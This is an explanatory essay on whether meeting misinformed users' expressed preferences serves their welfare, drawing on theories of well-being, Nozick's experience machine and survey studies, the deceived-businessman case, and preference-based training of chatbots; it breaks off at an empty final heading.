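# Whether satisfying users' expressed preferences is enough when users are misinformed about their circumstances

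## What it means to satisfy a user who has the facts wrong

Preference satisfaction is a common standard for judging products, public policies and, more recently, chatbots. By this standard, a product or policy serves people well to the extent that it gives them what they ask for, choose or rate highly. Misinformed users pose a problem for this standard. A misinformed user has a false or missing belief about their own situation that affects what they ask for or how they rate the result. Such a user can get exactly what they requested, and be pleased with it, while things go badly for them. Philosophers discussed such cases long before chatbots existed, mostly in debates about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it.

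In a hypothetical case, a recruiter tells Ruth, who works at a shipping firm, that another firm liked her very much and that paperwork should follow. Ruth mistakes this for a job offer, but the firm has a second candidate and hires him the next afternoon. That evening, unaware of this, Ruth asks a chatbot to make her clumsy resignation letter warmer and shorter. She is delighted with the new version, clicks the thumbs-up button and plans to hand the letter in the next morning.

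### Four things "satisfied" can mean

Ruth's expressed preference is what she says, asks for, chooses or rates highly, given what she believes at the time. She asked for a better letter and rated the result well, so the chatbot fully met her expressed preference. She also has plenty of felt satisfaction, which is a person's sense of having got what they want, whether or not they have.

A desire is fulfilled when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not they know it. Her desire for a good letter is fulfilled. But she wanted the letter because she was moving to a new job, and that desire is unfulfilled because the other firm hired someone else. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. If she knew about the hire, she would want to leave the letter unsent, and perhaps get some help looking for other openings.

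Everyday speech blurs felt satisfaction and desire fulfilment, but philosophers strictly distinguish them. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* explains that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs, and the person need not know about it or feel anything. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) treats preferences the same way. People may enjoy learning that the world has gone as they preferred, but their preferences can be satisfied without that enjoyment. So a "satisfied preference" in an economics paper can be quite different from a "satisfied customer" in a survey.

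Small changes to the story show that the four are distinct. Suppose the second candidate backs out on Wednesday night and the firm's director signs a contract for Ruth while she lies awake, convinced that she misheard the recruiter. She has what she wants but feels wretched. Or suppose the chatbot writes exactly the letter she described and it leaves her flat. She has what she asked for but doesn't feel satisfied. Now suppose the chatbot first asks whether she has the offer in writing. Ruth wanted a letter, so she finds the question impertinent and clicks thumbs-down, though it is the reply she would have wanted had she known the facts. Finally, if her boss accepts the letter on Thursday, Ruth gets one thing she really does want at that moment, to be out of the accounts office, but she would not want it if she knew the facts.

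### Three families of theories about well-being

None of this settles whether Ruth's life is going well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division of theories into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Hedonism is the best-known of the mental-state theories, which hold that only a person's own states of mind make their life go better or worse.

For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic source, measured both by their duration and intensity. By that measure, Ruth's Wednesday evening is going very well. But hedonists count her whole life, and the evening is short compared with the months without a salary that may follow, so they have as good a reason as anyone to wish that someone had told her. They cannot say, though, that the false belief is bad for Ruth in itself. If she never found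 out and never suffered for it, they would have nothing to set against the pleasure. Robert Nozick attacked this implication with his experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of convincing illusion.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, with stronger desires usually counting for more. Ruth's misfortune therefore begins on Wednesday afternoon, when the other firm hires someone else, before she feels anything. The letter doesn't benefit her either, for a reason that one of Heathwood's examples illustrates. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow doesn't benefit her when it falls. The usual conclusion is that only desires for things wanted for their own sake count, and Ruth wanted the letter only as a means to something else. Many desire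 theorists also count only what a person would want if informed, but this restriction has its own difficulties.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Ruth already lacks knowledge of her own situation, and by Friday she may also have lost the daily company of people she likes. Critics complain that such lists are elitist, and one reply is to add autonomy, which the Encyclopedia describes as the informed and reflective living of one's own life. Ruth is making her own decision, but it is hardly an informed one, so it's unclear how much of that good she gets from making it.

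The three families give the same verdict on Ruth's week as a whole because she learns the truth quickly and it hurts. Their verdicts would differ if she never learned it. Many of the mistakes people make about their jobs, health or money probably also come to light quickly and painfully. In those cases, a builder does not need to settle which theory of well-being is right to conclude that a delighted user can be in trouble.

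### Why economists and software builders rely on expressed preferences

Satisfying the letter of a misinformed request looks bad on every theory of welfare, but people still use requests and ratings as the measure, partly because they can be observed. According to Heathwood's history of the idea among economists, A. C. Pigou still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he wanted something measurable, so he proposed to reach those states indirectly, through the desires that people reveal in what they will pay. Later economists kept the measure but dropped the theory behind it, treating preference satisfaction as what welfare is. This was very convenient because pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, whereas choices are public, and an economist can use them to rank a person's options and put a price on the differences.

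The other part is respect. The economist John Harsanyi called it the principle of preference autonomy: in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The principle is appealing from Ruth's side, because she is an adult, it is her career, and she did not ask the assistant for its opinion of her plans. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn that an assistant that acts on what users truly want, and sets aside what they say, might benefit them at the expense of their control over their own lives. They tentatively propose that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits the user, when the user asks for this, and in the way the user expects. Ruth asked for the letter and got what she expected, but it does not benefit her.

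A more modest defence of the economists' practice can answer the objection from false beliefs, but it requires giving up the claim that welfare is preference satisfaction. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject that claim, conceding that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They argue that economists need preferences only to be good evidence of welfare, which they are when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. This view has the advantage of staying neutral between hedonism, desire theories and other accounts of welfare. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, also denies that well-being consists in satisfying even informed and rational preferences.

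However, the evidence is weakest when users are misinformed. Ruth is a good judge of letters and, as far as anyone can tell, of jobs. But on Wednesday evening she is missing one fact, which makes her a bad judge of whether handing in this letter will serve her. Her thumbs-up is still decent evidence about the prose but poor evidence about her welfare, and the click doesn't distinguish between the two.

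Builders of AI systems adopted much of this way of thinking, often without the modest version's conditions. *Alignment* means making a system behave as people want or ought to want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) opposes what it calls the "preferentist" view, that a system aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. The papers were collected by following citations from four influential ones, all on training models with human preferences, so the 82% is probably higher than it would be across the whole field, though it fairly represents work on the methods behind today's chatbots.

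A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text, so developers have to adapt it into an assistant. In the common procedure, called training on human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a preference model (Gabriel and colleagues call it a reward model), which takes in a conversation and returns a score predicting how well people will like the answer. A standard way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that if two answers score a and b, a rater picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%. Developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Some developers skip the separate preference model and train directly on the picks, and as Smart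 and colleagues describe, another AI model now often does the picking.

The score, then, depends on the text of the conversation and on what raters tend to like, not on Ruth's actual prospects. A rater reads in her prompt that she has a new job, cannot call the firm to check, and compares the two letters only as pieces of writing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes this gap to the form of the data, since a preference ranks A above B without recording why the person holds it. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) adds that developers working from such datasets may lack information about the individuals behind the choices. The training data therefore does not distinguish choices based on false beliefs from those based on true ones.

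### Well off, wronged, and fit to aim at

Even if Ruth is worse off, it does not follow that the chatbot should not have written the letter. The case raises three questions, which can have different answers.

Theories of well-being address whether the user is well off, which is separate from whether anyone has wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, since one can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still forbid all interference with people who fall short of it. If the recruiter spoke loosely but in good faith, Ruth could lose her livelihood without anyone having wronged her. If the recruiter lied to free up her old post for another client, she would have a grievance even if a better job turned up by luck the next day. Whether she has a complaint against the chatbot's makers likewise depends on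 the circumstances. If the chatbot had only the draft she pasted in, it is hard to see what she could hold against them. If it also had access to her inbox, where the rejection sat unread, she could reasonably ask why they had built something that would polish the letter without mentioning the rejection.

A builder deciding whether to aim at this kind of satisfaction is choosing a policy for a great many conversations. Most people who want a resignation letter presumably have somewhere to go, or good reasons to leave anyway, and a chatbot that cross-examined all of them would be tiresome and a little insulting. So it may be all right to give Ruth her letter, but still a mistake to count her thumbs-up as a success and train the next model to earn more like it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks what an artificial agent should do when its user lacks important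 information about their own situation, and distinguishes six possible targets for such an agent: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. For most users these will largely coincide, but for Ruth the first three seem to support writing the letter, while the others support asking about the offer. Gabriel and colleagues later advised developers against relying on preferences or intentions alone, partly because commercial pressure favours assistants that users like over assistants that do them the most good.

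Cases of misinformed satisfaction differ from one another in four respects that bear on these questions.

1. Who caused the false belief. A recruiter's loose talk caused Ruth's. Other people deceive themselves, or believe a relative's lie, or pick up the error from the very system they are rating. In that last case the good rating is worth least as evidence, since the system helped to produce the belief behind it, and the complaint against the builder is at its strongest.
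2. Whether the person ever feels the cost. Ruth will, within days. An amateur painter who dies believing that strangers bought his pictures, when his sister bought every one, never does. The theories of well-being agree about Ruth and disagree about him.
3. Whether the person agreed to the risk of error. Ruth agreed to nothing of the kind. The audience at a magic show did, and so did a patient who joined a drug trial knowing that she might get a dummy pill. Agreement can make permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who agrees, provided it meets certain conditions, among them some understanding of what one is agreeing to.
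4. Whether the person could find out. This affects how much a builder can fairly leave to the user. Ruth needed one phone call, and a single question from the chatbot might have prompted it. Someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless, a day's drive from the nearest doctor, may have only the answer on the screen.

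## The experience machine: choosing a life of illusion

Ruth would have found out about her mistake within days. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined someone who, by her own choice, never finds out. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described a machine that gives people any experience they want. A person picks her experiences beforehand, then floats in a tank while "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate her brain so that she believes she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in and expected most to refuse.

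Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and made two changes that matter here. In the 1974 version, the person plugs in for life but comes out of the tank briefly every two years to choose her next two years of experiences. In the 1989 version, she plugs in for the rest of her life without breaks and will not remember having chosen to enter, so that "no pleasures will get ruined by realizing they are machine-produced". The later operators are friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy instead of neuropsychologists. In both versions everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the later version for studying well-being, because the breaks distract readers from the choice between a life in touch with reality and a life of illusion.

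### The argument against hedonism

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out Nozick's argument in three lines:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject one of its premises. The second premise looks secure, because the machine can supply more pleasure than an ordinary life and hedonists count nothing else. It holds equally for other mental-state theories. One of them identifies well-being with felt satisfaction, the belief that one is getting what one wants, and the machine can provide as much of that as anyone could want.

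Some philosophers have tried to deny the second premise anyway. Fred Feldman proposed a hedonism in which a pleasure taken in something true adds more to a life than an equal pleasure taken in something false. That avoids the objection, but it means admitting that two people with the same states of mind can be unequally well off, which mental-state theorists set out to deny. Another suggestion is that no machine could supply the full pleasures of free choice or of love. Bramble has some sympathy with the point about love but argues that, in either case, the missing pleasures would have to be so valuable that nothing else in the machine could make up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this suggestion changes the thought experiment, since Nozick stipulated that the machine gives people the experience of loving and being loved.

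Bramble thinks that Nozick never argued for the first premise and trusted readers to find it obvious. Many critics have nevertheless read him as arguing that the machine is not best for people because they would not choose it. That would be a poor argument against hedonism, because it assumes that well-being depends on what people want. Nozick explicitly rejected it in 1989, writing that "connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that this importance is why we desire it. On Bramble's reading, Nozick asks about plugging in only to help readers see that the machine would be bad for them, and his argument would stand without the question.

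A second version of the argument does rest on what people prefer. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) gives its main steps. The vast majority of reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, say they prefer reality to the machine, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Concluding that reality is good for them takes a further step. Most people care about wealth, but it hardly follows that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests treating this step, too, as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people value reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. Surveys can directly weaken this version, but their effect on Bramble's is less straightforward.

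### The person who wants to go in

Desire theorists have usually thought that the experience machine is not an objection to their theory. Most people want to actually write a novel and have real friends, and someone in the machine does neither, however sure she is that she does. She feels completely satisfied, but very few of her desires are fulfilled, so a desire theorist can agree with Nozick that her life is going badly.

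This defence depends on what the person wants, and some people want to enter the machine. Suppose that Irene, a piano tuner with an ordinary life and no dependants, would love the experience of a concert career and does not mind whether there is any audience. She reads the documentation, tries the machine for a weekend, hears out her sceptical sister and signs up for life. By her own standards, she is about to get what she wants. If all her desires are about how things feel from the inside, a desire theorist will assess her life just as a mental-state theorist would. So if the machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is a serious problem for desire theorists too. Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue for this conditional claim in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*. Bramble reaches a similar conclusion by considering how we react to people like Irene. He says we tend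 not to think that plugging in would be best for them. Instead, we think they are making some kind of mistake that does not come from misunderstanding their own preferences.

Irene's case is a harder test than Ruth's of the claim that expressed preferences are enough. Someone who thinks preferences are what matters can say that Ruth's informed preference should have counted instead. That reply doesn't help with Irene, whose expressed preference is already informed, because she knows when she signs that the concert halls will be fake. Afterwards she will be delighted. If her life still goes badly, then more information would not be enough to make preference satisfaction a reliable guide to well-being. If it goes well, she is one of the best examples in favor of relying on expressed preferences.

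A desire theorist can reply that Irene will still want things inside the machine. She will become fond of her accompanist, and when he falls ill she will want him to recover. That desire cannot be fulfilled because there is no accompanist, and over forty years many of her other desires would fail in the same way without her knowing. This reply works for any Irene we can easily picture, but not for someone who could be devoted to an accompanist and truly indifferent to whether he exists. Our feelings about such an odd person may be unreliable, though, since we probably keep picturing somebody more normal.

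The other reply is to accept that the machine is best for Irene. Lowe and Stenberg's second objection to this reply asks whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. One reason to think so is that most ambitions are hard to achieve, while the machine can completely fulfil a desire for certain experiences. If a good life consists of fulfilled desires, a struggling novelist would seem to have a reason to find a hypnotist who could replace her literary ambitions with a desire to plug in. Desire theorists who find this repellent need to explain why. They might say that only the desires she already has count, or that a desire implanted for convenience doesn't. Either answer adds a condition about where desires come from. Without such a condition, a company could benefit its customers by giving them easily satisfied desires and then satisfying them.

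### What people choose in surveys

For decades most philosophers thought the first premise needed no defence. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, listed twenty-eight who had said the machine refutes hedonism or mental-state theories in general. He and others then began to test whether a concern for reality plays any part in people's refusal to plug in.

The most discussed rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Xiao, Lam and colleagues credit Samuelson and Zeckhauser with the first controlled experiments on it, in 1988. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two everyday examples. When researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. In the other example, two groups of electricity customers, one with expensive,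 reliable power and one with cheap, unreliable power, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their own, and only 6% wanted what the other group had. Perhaps people refuse the machine for a similar reason, because it would mean giving up the life they are used to.

One way to check is to reverse the story, so that staying in the machine is the status quo. Felipe De Brigard did this as a graduate student in North Carolina. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor who tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug them. In different versions, the visitor says nothing about their real life, or says that they are prisoners in a maximum security jail, that they are multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, or only that life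 outside is not at all like the life they know.

For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes. Each survey contained one of seven stories. One was Nozick's 1974 version. Another was about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he will forget having chosen. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Dividing his life evenly was meant to leave no status quo to favour, and people were expected to judge more calmly on a stranger's behalf.

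Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive alternatives, including an experience pill. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, presented a tidied-up version of the original offer to American adults online. In one variant, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Researchers | Choice described | People asked | Share for the machine (or pill) |
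|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter, in Nozick's 1974 version | 79 | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter, in a short version | not given here | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take an experience pill | not given here | 53% |
| Weijers | Enter, in a tidied-up version | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | Enter, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |
| Weijers | Boris, half his life already in the machine | about 80 | 55% |
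| De Brigard | Stay in; nothing known about real life | about 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; real life not at all like this one | about 24 | 59% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; real life as an artist in Monaco | about 24 | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; real life in prison | about 24 | 87% |

People often summarise De Brigard's results by saying that only 13% chose reality once the story was reversed, and the Internet Encyclopedia gives that figure. It comes from the prison version alone, in which three of 24 students preferred jail. Most people would avoid a maximum security prison whatever they thought about illusion or change. The other versions are more informative, and about half of the students in them chose to leave. Surprisingly, a fortune in Monaco attracted no more students (50%) than an unknown life did (54%), though the groups were so small that this gap amounts to one student. Both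 figures are far below the 84% who chose reality in response to Nozick's original story, but De Brigard never gave that story to his own students, so the 84% comes from different people in a different country.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias now favours the machine. He also suggests that many people may think contact with reality and pleasure are both good for them, but that pleasure matters more. That would explain why far more students stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco, and why a slim majority sent Boris back to the place where he had enjoyed himself. When Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality, though comparing equally pleasant lives has its own difficulties.

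Weijers's own breakdown suggests that status quo bias explains only part of people's reluctance to use the machine. Moving from Nozick's version to the Boris version raised support for the machine by about 40 percentage points. He attributes roughly 16 of these to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

Even those 12 points might not reflect a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argues that people have good reason to hold on to particular things they value, such as the people and places they know. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concedes that this would fit De Brigard's results and his own as well as status quo bias does. The 2018 survey is further evidence for Smith's view. Support for the machine rose from 42% to 68% when participants learned that their families and friends had already gone in. Participants would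 have met only simulated family and friends inside either way, but staying out no longer meant being with the real ones. Much of what people want from reality therefore seems to be each other's company.

Many participants also failed to accept the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Weijers found this in 34% of those who turned down Nozick's machine, some of whom worried that it might break down. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers and laypeople, failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. Some wrote that they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. These reasons are admirable, but they don't answer a question about one's own well-being. Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the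 experience machine really tell us*, argues that intuitions don't always respond to instructions to disregard a worry, and that the story needs concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant. Some of the responses were classified harshly, however. Weijers counted people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as overreacting, although its artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing.

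An experience pill makes people feel better but leaves them seeing the world as it is, so the 53% who would take it were not choosing illusion. Part of the rise from 29% may come from pills being familiar, but it is also what one would expect if many people welcome extra pleasure and object to the false beliefs that come with the machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, but they also aren't choosing illusion, because they know those worlds are virtual.

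In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, Smith argues that surveys are almost worthless as tests here because respondents lack the emotions of someone facing the real choice. The Internet Encyclopedia answers that calm people may be better judges of what is valuable. That seems right if the question is what would be good for someone, but it does little to help predict how many people would buy a machine.

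### Bramble's reply to the surveys

Bramble thinks most of this does not weaken Nozick's argument, because the first premise concerns what would be best for a person. Nozick could grant that people refuse to plug in because they are frightened of wires or attached to their routines. We can set the choice aside and ask whether it would be best for someone to be in a machine that never in fact breaks down. Bramble says most people who ask themselves this answer no.

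This is a good reply to De Brigard, who asked students what they would want. It is much weaker against Weijers, who asked what would be best for Boris and found a small majority for the machine. The online survey asked participants what would be best for themselves, and 42% chose to enter, which is too many to fit Bramble's description of those who would welcome the machine as "rare individuals". Boris is a special case, though, because nearly all of his worst experiences happened in reality, and Nozick meant his question for people whose lives are about average. Someone in constant pain could reasonably want to enter without casting doubt on the premise.

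Bias could also distort the judgement about well-being itself. Matthew Silverstein suggests that we learn to want contact with reality because wanting it tends to make us happy, and that our intuitions about well-being then follow our desires. Roger Crisp's account is evolutionary: early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive and so did better. Bramble asks how wanting something for oneself turns into a conviction that it is good for strangers, and which intuitions about well-being would survive this kind of explanation. The second question should particularly worry hedonists, since the conviction that pleasure is good presumably has an evolutionary history too.

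The surveys give philosophers less reason to assume, as they once did, that everyone accepts the first premise. But they don't rescue hedonism, which implies that the machine is best whenever it offers more pleasure, because many people still disagree. The evidence better fits a moderate view, on which contact with reality has some value but people will give it up for enough pleasure, or when the people they love are no longer there. On that view, Irene loses something by entering the machine, but whether she loses more than she gains depends on how good her life outside was. The case for overruling her is therefore much weaker than the case for telling Ruth about the other candidate.

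### Consent that the entrant forgets

Whether anyone wrongs Irene is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on her signature. Paul, by contrast, made no choice, because technicians connected him to the same machine while he slept. Bramble uses a sleeper like Paul to answer the suggestion that plugging in is bad because it kills the entrant. On that view, erasing the entrant's memory of her choice might break the continuity of her mind, so that a new consciousness takes over. Paul has no such memory to erase, yet the machine still doesn't seem best for him.

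The same comparison shows that consent can affect whether someone has been wronged even if it doesn't affect how well off they are. Irene and Paul enjoy the same concerts and are equally wrong about where they are. Hedonists have to say that the two are equally well off, and anyone who thinks that contact with reality is good for people whether or not they want it will find the same loss in both lives. Only a desire theorist has a reason to rank Irene higher, since she wanted this and he did not. But on any of these views Paul has a grievance, because the technicians took his friends, his work and the rest of his life in the world without asking him, while Irene chose to give all that up.

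However, she knew about the tank when she agreed, and she will not know about it for the next forty years. One reason to think that her agreement still covers those years is that she agreed to the ignorance too. An operator who broke in to remind her would spoil what she had asked for. People also make ordinary agreements that they cannot reconsider while they are in effect. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot renew her consent, and the surgeon does not wrong her by continuing the operation.

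But the patient wakes up after a few hours and can object to anything further. Consent to something long-lasting normally holds only while the person is free to withdraw it, and Irene cannot withdraw hers because she does not know there is anything to withdraw from. After ten years of imaginary friendships, she might come to care more about honesty than she ever did about music, and might be appalled at what she had signed if she knew about it.

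Nozick's 1974 version is better in this respect. Every two years the person comes out of the tank, learns the truth and decides what to do next, so she never agrees to more than two years of ignorance at a time. However, about 9% of those who refused the machine in Weijers's survey said, roughly, that getting out every two years would be depressing. The breaks also make the thought experiment less useful for isolating the value of reality, but an operator who wanted Irene's consent to stay valid would have good reason to keep them.

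Irene's consent also depends on how much of her the machine changes. Christopher Belshaw, another philosopher, points out that a person who knows she is nothing special would find it odd to be suddenly rivalling Proust, so the operators would have to alter far more than one memory to convince her. If they altered so much that someone else woke up in the tank, Irene's signature would not count as that person's consent, because nobody can agree to a lifetime of deception on another's behalf. The Internet Encyclopedia takes the story to imply that the entrant survives, in which case the consent is at least her own.

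Irene's consent covers only what the operators told her. She agreed to believe in audiences that don't exist, but not to let the operators switch her to a cheaper program after five years or use her savings to buy more tanks. Either would wrong her without her noticing. If the operators asked her, inside the illusion, how her life was going, she would give it the highest rating, and so would Paul.

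## The deceived businessman: a contented life built on other people's lies

Irene arranged for everyone she meets in the tank to be a simulation. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (1994), in *Me and My Life*, described a man who lives among real people and doesn't know they are lying to him, and used the case to ask what a contented man can lack. In the retelling by Kiron (1997), in *Economics and the Good, I*, a businessman dies believing that his family loves him, the community respects him and he has built a successful company. In fact his family has been nice to him only to protect its own interests, the community thinks he is a spy, and his business partner has embezzled all the company's funds. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) uses a version from Kagan's later textbook, in which the wife is also having an affair and a second businessman correctly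 believes all the same things about his own life.

The worry is older than this story. *Death* (Nagel 1970) defends the view that dying can be bad for a person even though he will not be around to suffer from it. Nagel noticed that one common objection, "what you don't know can't hurt you", would also rule out many other misfortunes. It implies that a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, so long as it never causes him pain. It also implies that it is not bad for him if, after his death, people come to believe that his brother wrote all his books. Nagel found these conclusions drastic and asked what assumptions about good and evil could lead to them.

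The businessman is much more like a misinformed user than anyone in a tank is. He did not choose to live with lies, so nobody can appeal to his consent. Most of what he believes is true. His house, his dinners and his wife are real, and he is wrong only about what certain people feel and do. He could also have found out, by opening the company's accounts or coming home early. And like Ruth with her resignation letter, he acts on his mistakes. Suppose he asks a lawyer to draw up a will leaving his shares to his partner, who he believes is loyal. The lawyer writes a will that meets his expressed preference exactly, and he is grateful, but it rewards the man who robbed him.

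### Two lives that feel the same

People's answers about whether they would enter an experience machine also reflect fear of the machine, habit and duties to family. Some philosophers avoid this by asking which of two whole lives is better for the person living it. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) compares the lives of P and Q. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave, kind and loving, chooses her own course and enjoys all of it. Q spends her whole life connected to a machine that replays P's experiences to her. The two lives feel identical, so a hedonist has to say that they contain equal well-being. Crisp defends hedonism but admits that most of us will recoil from this conclusion.

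Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues against hedonism by comparing two people whose experiences are identical. In Weijers and Nicholls's summary, A lives in reality, B lives in a machine, and nobody depends on B.

1. A is higher in welfare than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in welfare than B.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Neither A nor B switches from one life to another, so status quo bias can't affect the judgment, and the premises include no claim about what anyone would choose. Lin considers the argument only moderately strong, since it gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

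Comparing the two businessmen avoids one problem with comparing P and Q. P has written a novel and Q hasn't, so someone who ranks P higher may simply be impressed by achievement. Both businessmen went to work and raised children, and they differ mainly in how other people felt about them and what those people did behind their backs.

The best evidence of how widely people share Lin's first premise comes from a case about the machine, not the businessman. In Rowland's version of the Boris story, which offers two equally happy lives, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. Rowland recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them that half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and half in real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine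 would be safer or more pleasant.

However, the form had no third box, so a convinced hedonist, who thinks the choice makes no difference, could not say so. Rowland replies that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. Only one vote for the machine lacks another explanation, so probably only a couple of respondents were indifferent. The written comments support this, since only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and most said something about reality mattering in itself.

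This reply assumes that people with no real preference pick at random. Weijers and Nicholls give a reason to doubt it, which they call the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that only experiences matter and gives a 1% chance to the view that contact with reality is also good for people. If she has to choose between two equally pleasant lives, she should take the real one, because she gives up no pleasure and it might be better. If contact with reality would be worth v units of well-being on the view she doubts, the real life is worth 0.01v more to her in expectation, so she has a reason to choose it however small v is. Anyone less than completely certain has the same reason, so a group of near-hedonists could produce a vote as lopsided as Rowland's. Weijers raises the same objection to the businessman case, since the honest life has all the same pleasures plus real love and respect.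 Similarly, he argues, someone who thinks that only truth, beauty and friendship are good for people should still choose the happier of two lives that contain them equally, and her choice would not refute her theory.

The freebie problem is serious for arguments from choice but does less damage to Lin's first premise, which is a judgement about who is better off. Someone can pick the honest life to play safe without having any reason to believe that the deceived man did worse. If someone asked the near-hedonist for her opinion instead of her choice, she should say that the two men probably did equally well. Many people who hear about the businessman pity him, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss hardly explains their pity. Weijers and Nicholls treat choosing, preferring and judging as equivalent in most cases, and they may well be equivalent on a form with two boxes, but a third box would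 have helped to separate them.

### Villains, dupes and a kinder deception

Pity can have other causes, though. The people around the businessman are greedy and callous, and disgust at them may affect how we judge his life. Rowland lists Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer among the philosophers who think that biases and irrelevant factors distort intuitions about the machine, and moral disapproval is an obvious candidate in a story where people behave so badly. Weijers notes that the man is morally wronged and adds several other factors that may also distort our judgment. The businessman looks like a dupe. Readers have to accept that years of pretence never made a hug less tender. They also know about infidelity from affairs that came to light and ended badly, so they struggle to imagine one that does neither.

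Weijers therefore offers a gentler story. Jenny and Fred are happily married atheists, and her favourite pastime is picking apart religious arguments with him. A few years into the marriage, Fred secretly converts to an obscure religion. He keeps up the conversations because she loves them, watches services online when she isn't around and deletes his browsing history. His new faith celebrates marriage, so he becomes a more attentive husband. The couple die together in a hot air balloon accident without Jenny ever suspecting. Weijers asks whether she had a better life than a second Jenny, who was less happy but whose husband took up an online game instead and deceived her about nothing important.

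Someone who thinks the deceived Jenny is better off has to accept that the benefits of a deception can outweigh its harm, but not that it does no harm. Jenny also gets a better relationship, which many opponents of hedonism count as good for her in its own right. She is wrong about Fred's religion but right that he loves her, so a closer test of the businessman's case would need a husband who feels nothing for her but convincingly pretends to love her.

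Another way to remove the villains is to look at cases in which nobody is deceiving anyone. Nagel mentions a man who happily fritters away his life trying to find a way to talk to asparagus plants. Nobody has wronged him, yet his good spirits seem fairly unimportant when we ask how his life went. He is arguably a fool, which may also affect our verdict. Another case avoids this problem. A plant breeder dies believing that her wheat fed a province, but a warehouse had mixed up the labels and the seed never left the building. Nobody deceived her, and she did nothing foolish. Her life still seems to have gone less well than she thought, but the loss feels milder than the businessman's. Disapproval of his family therefore probably explains some, but not all, of our reaction to him.

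### What the theories conclude

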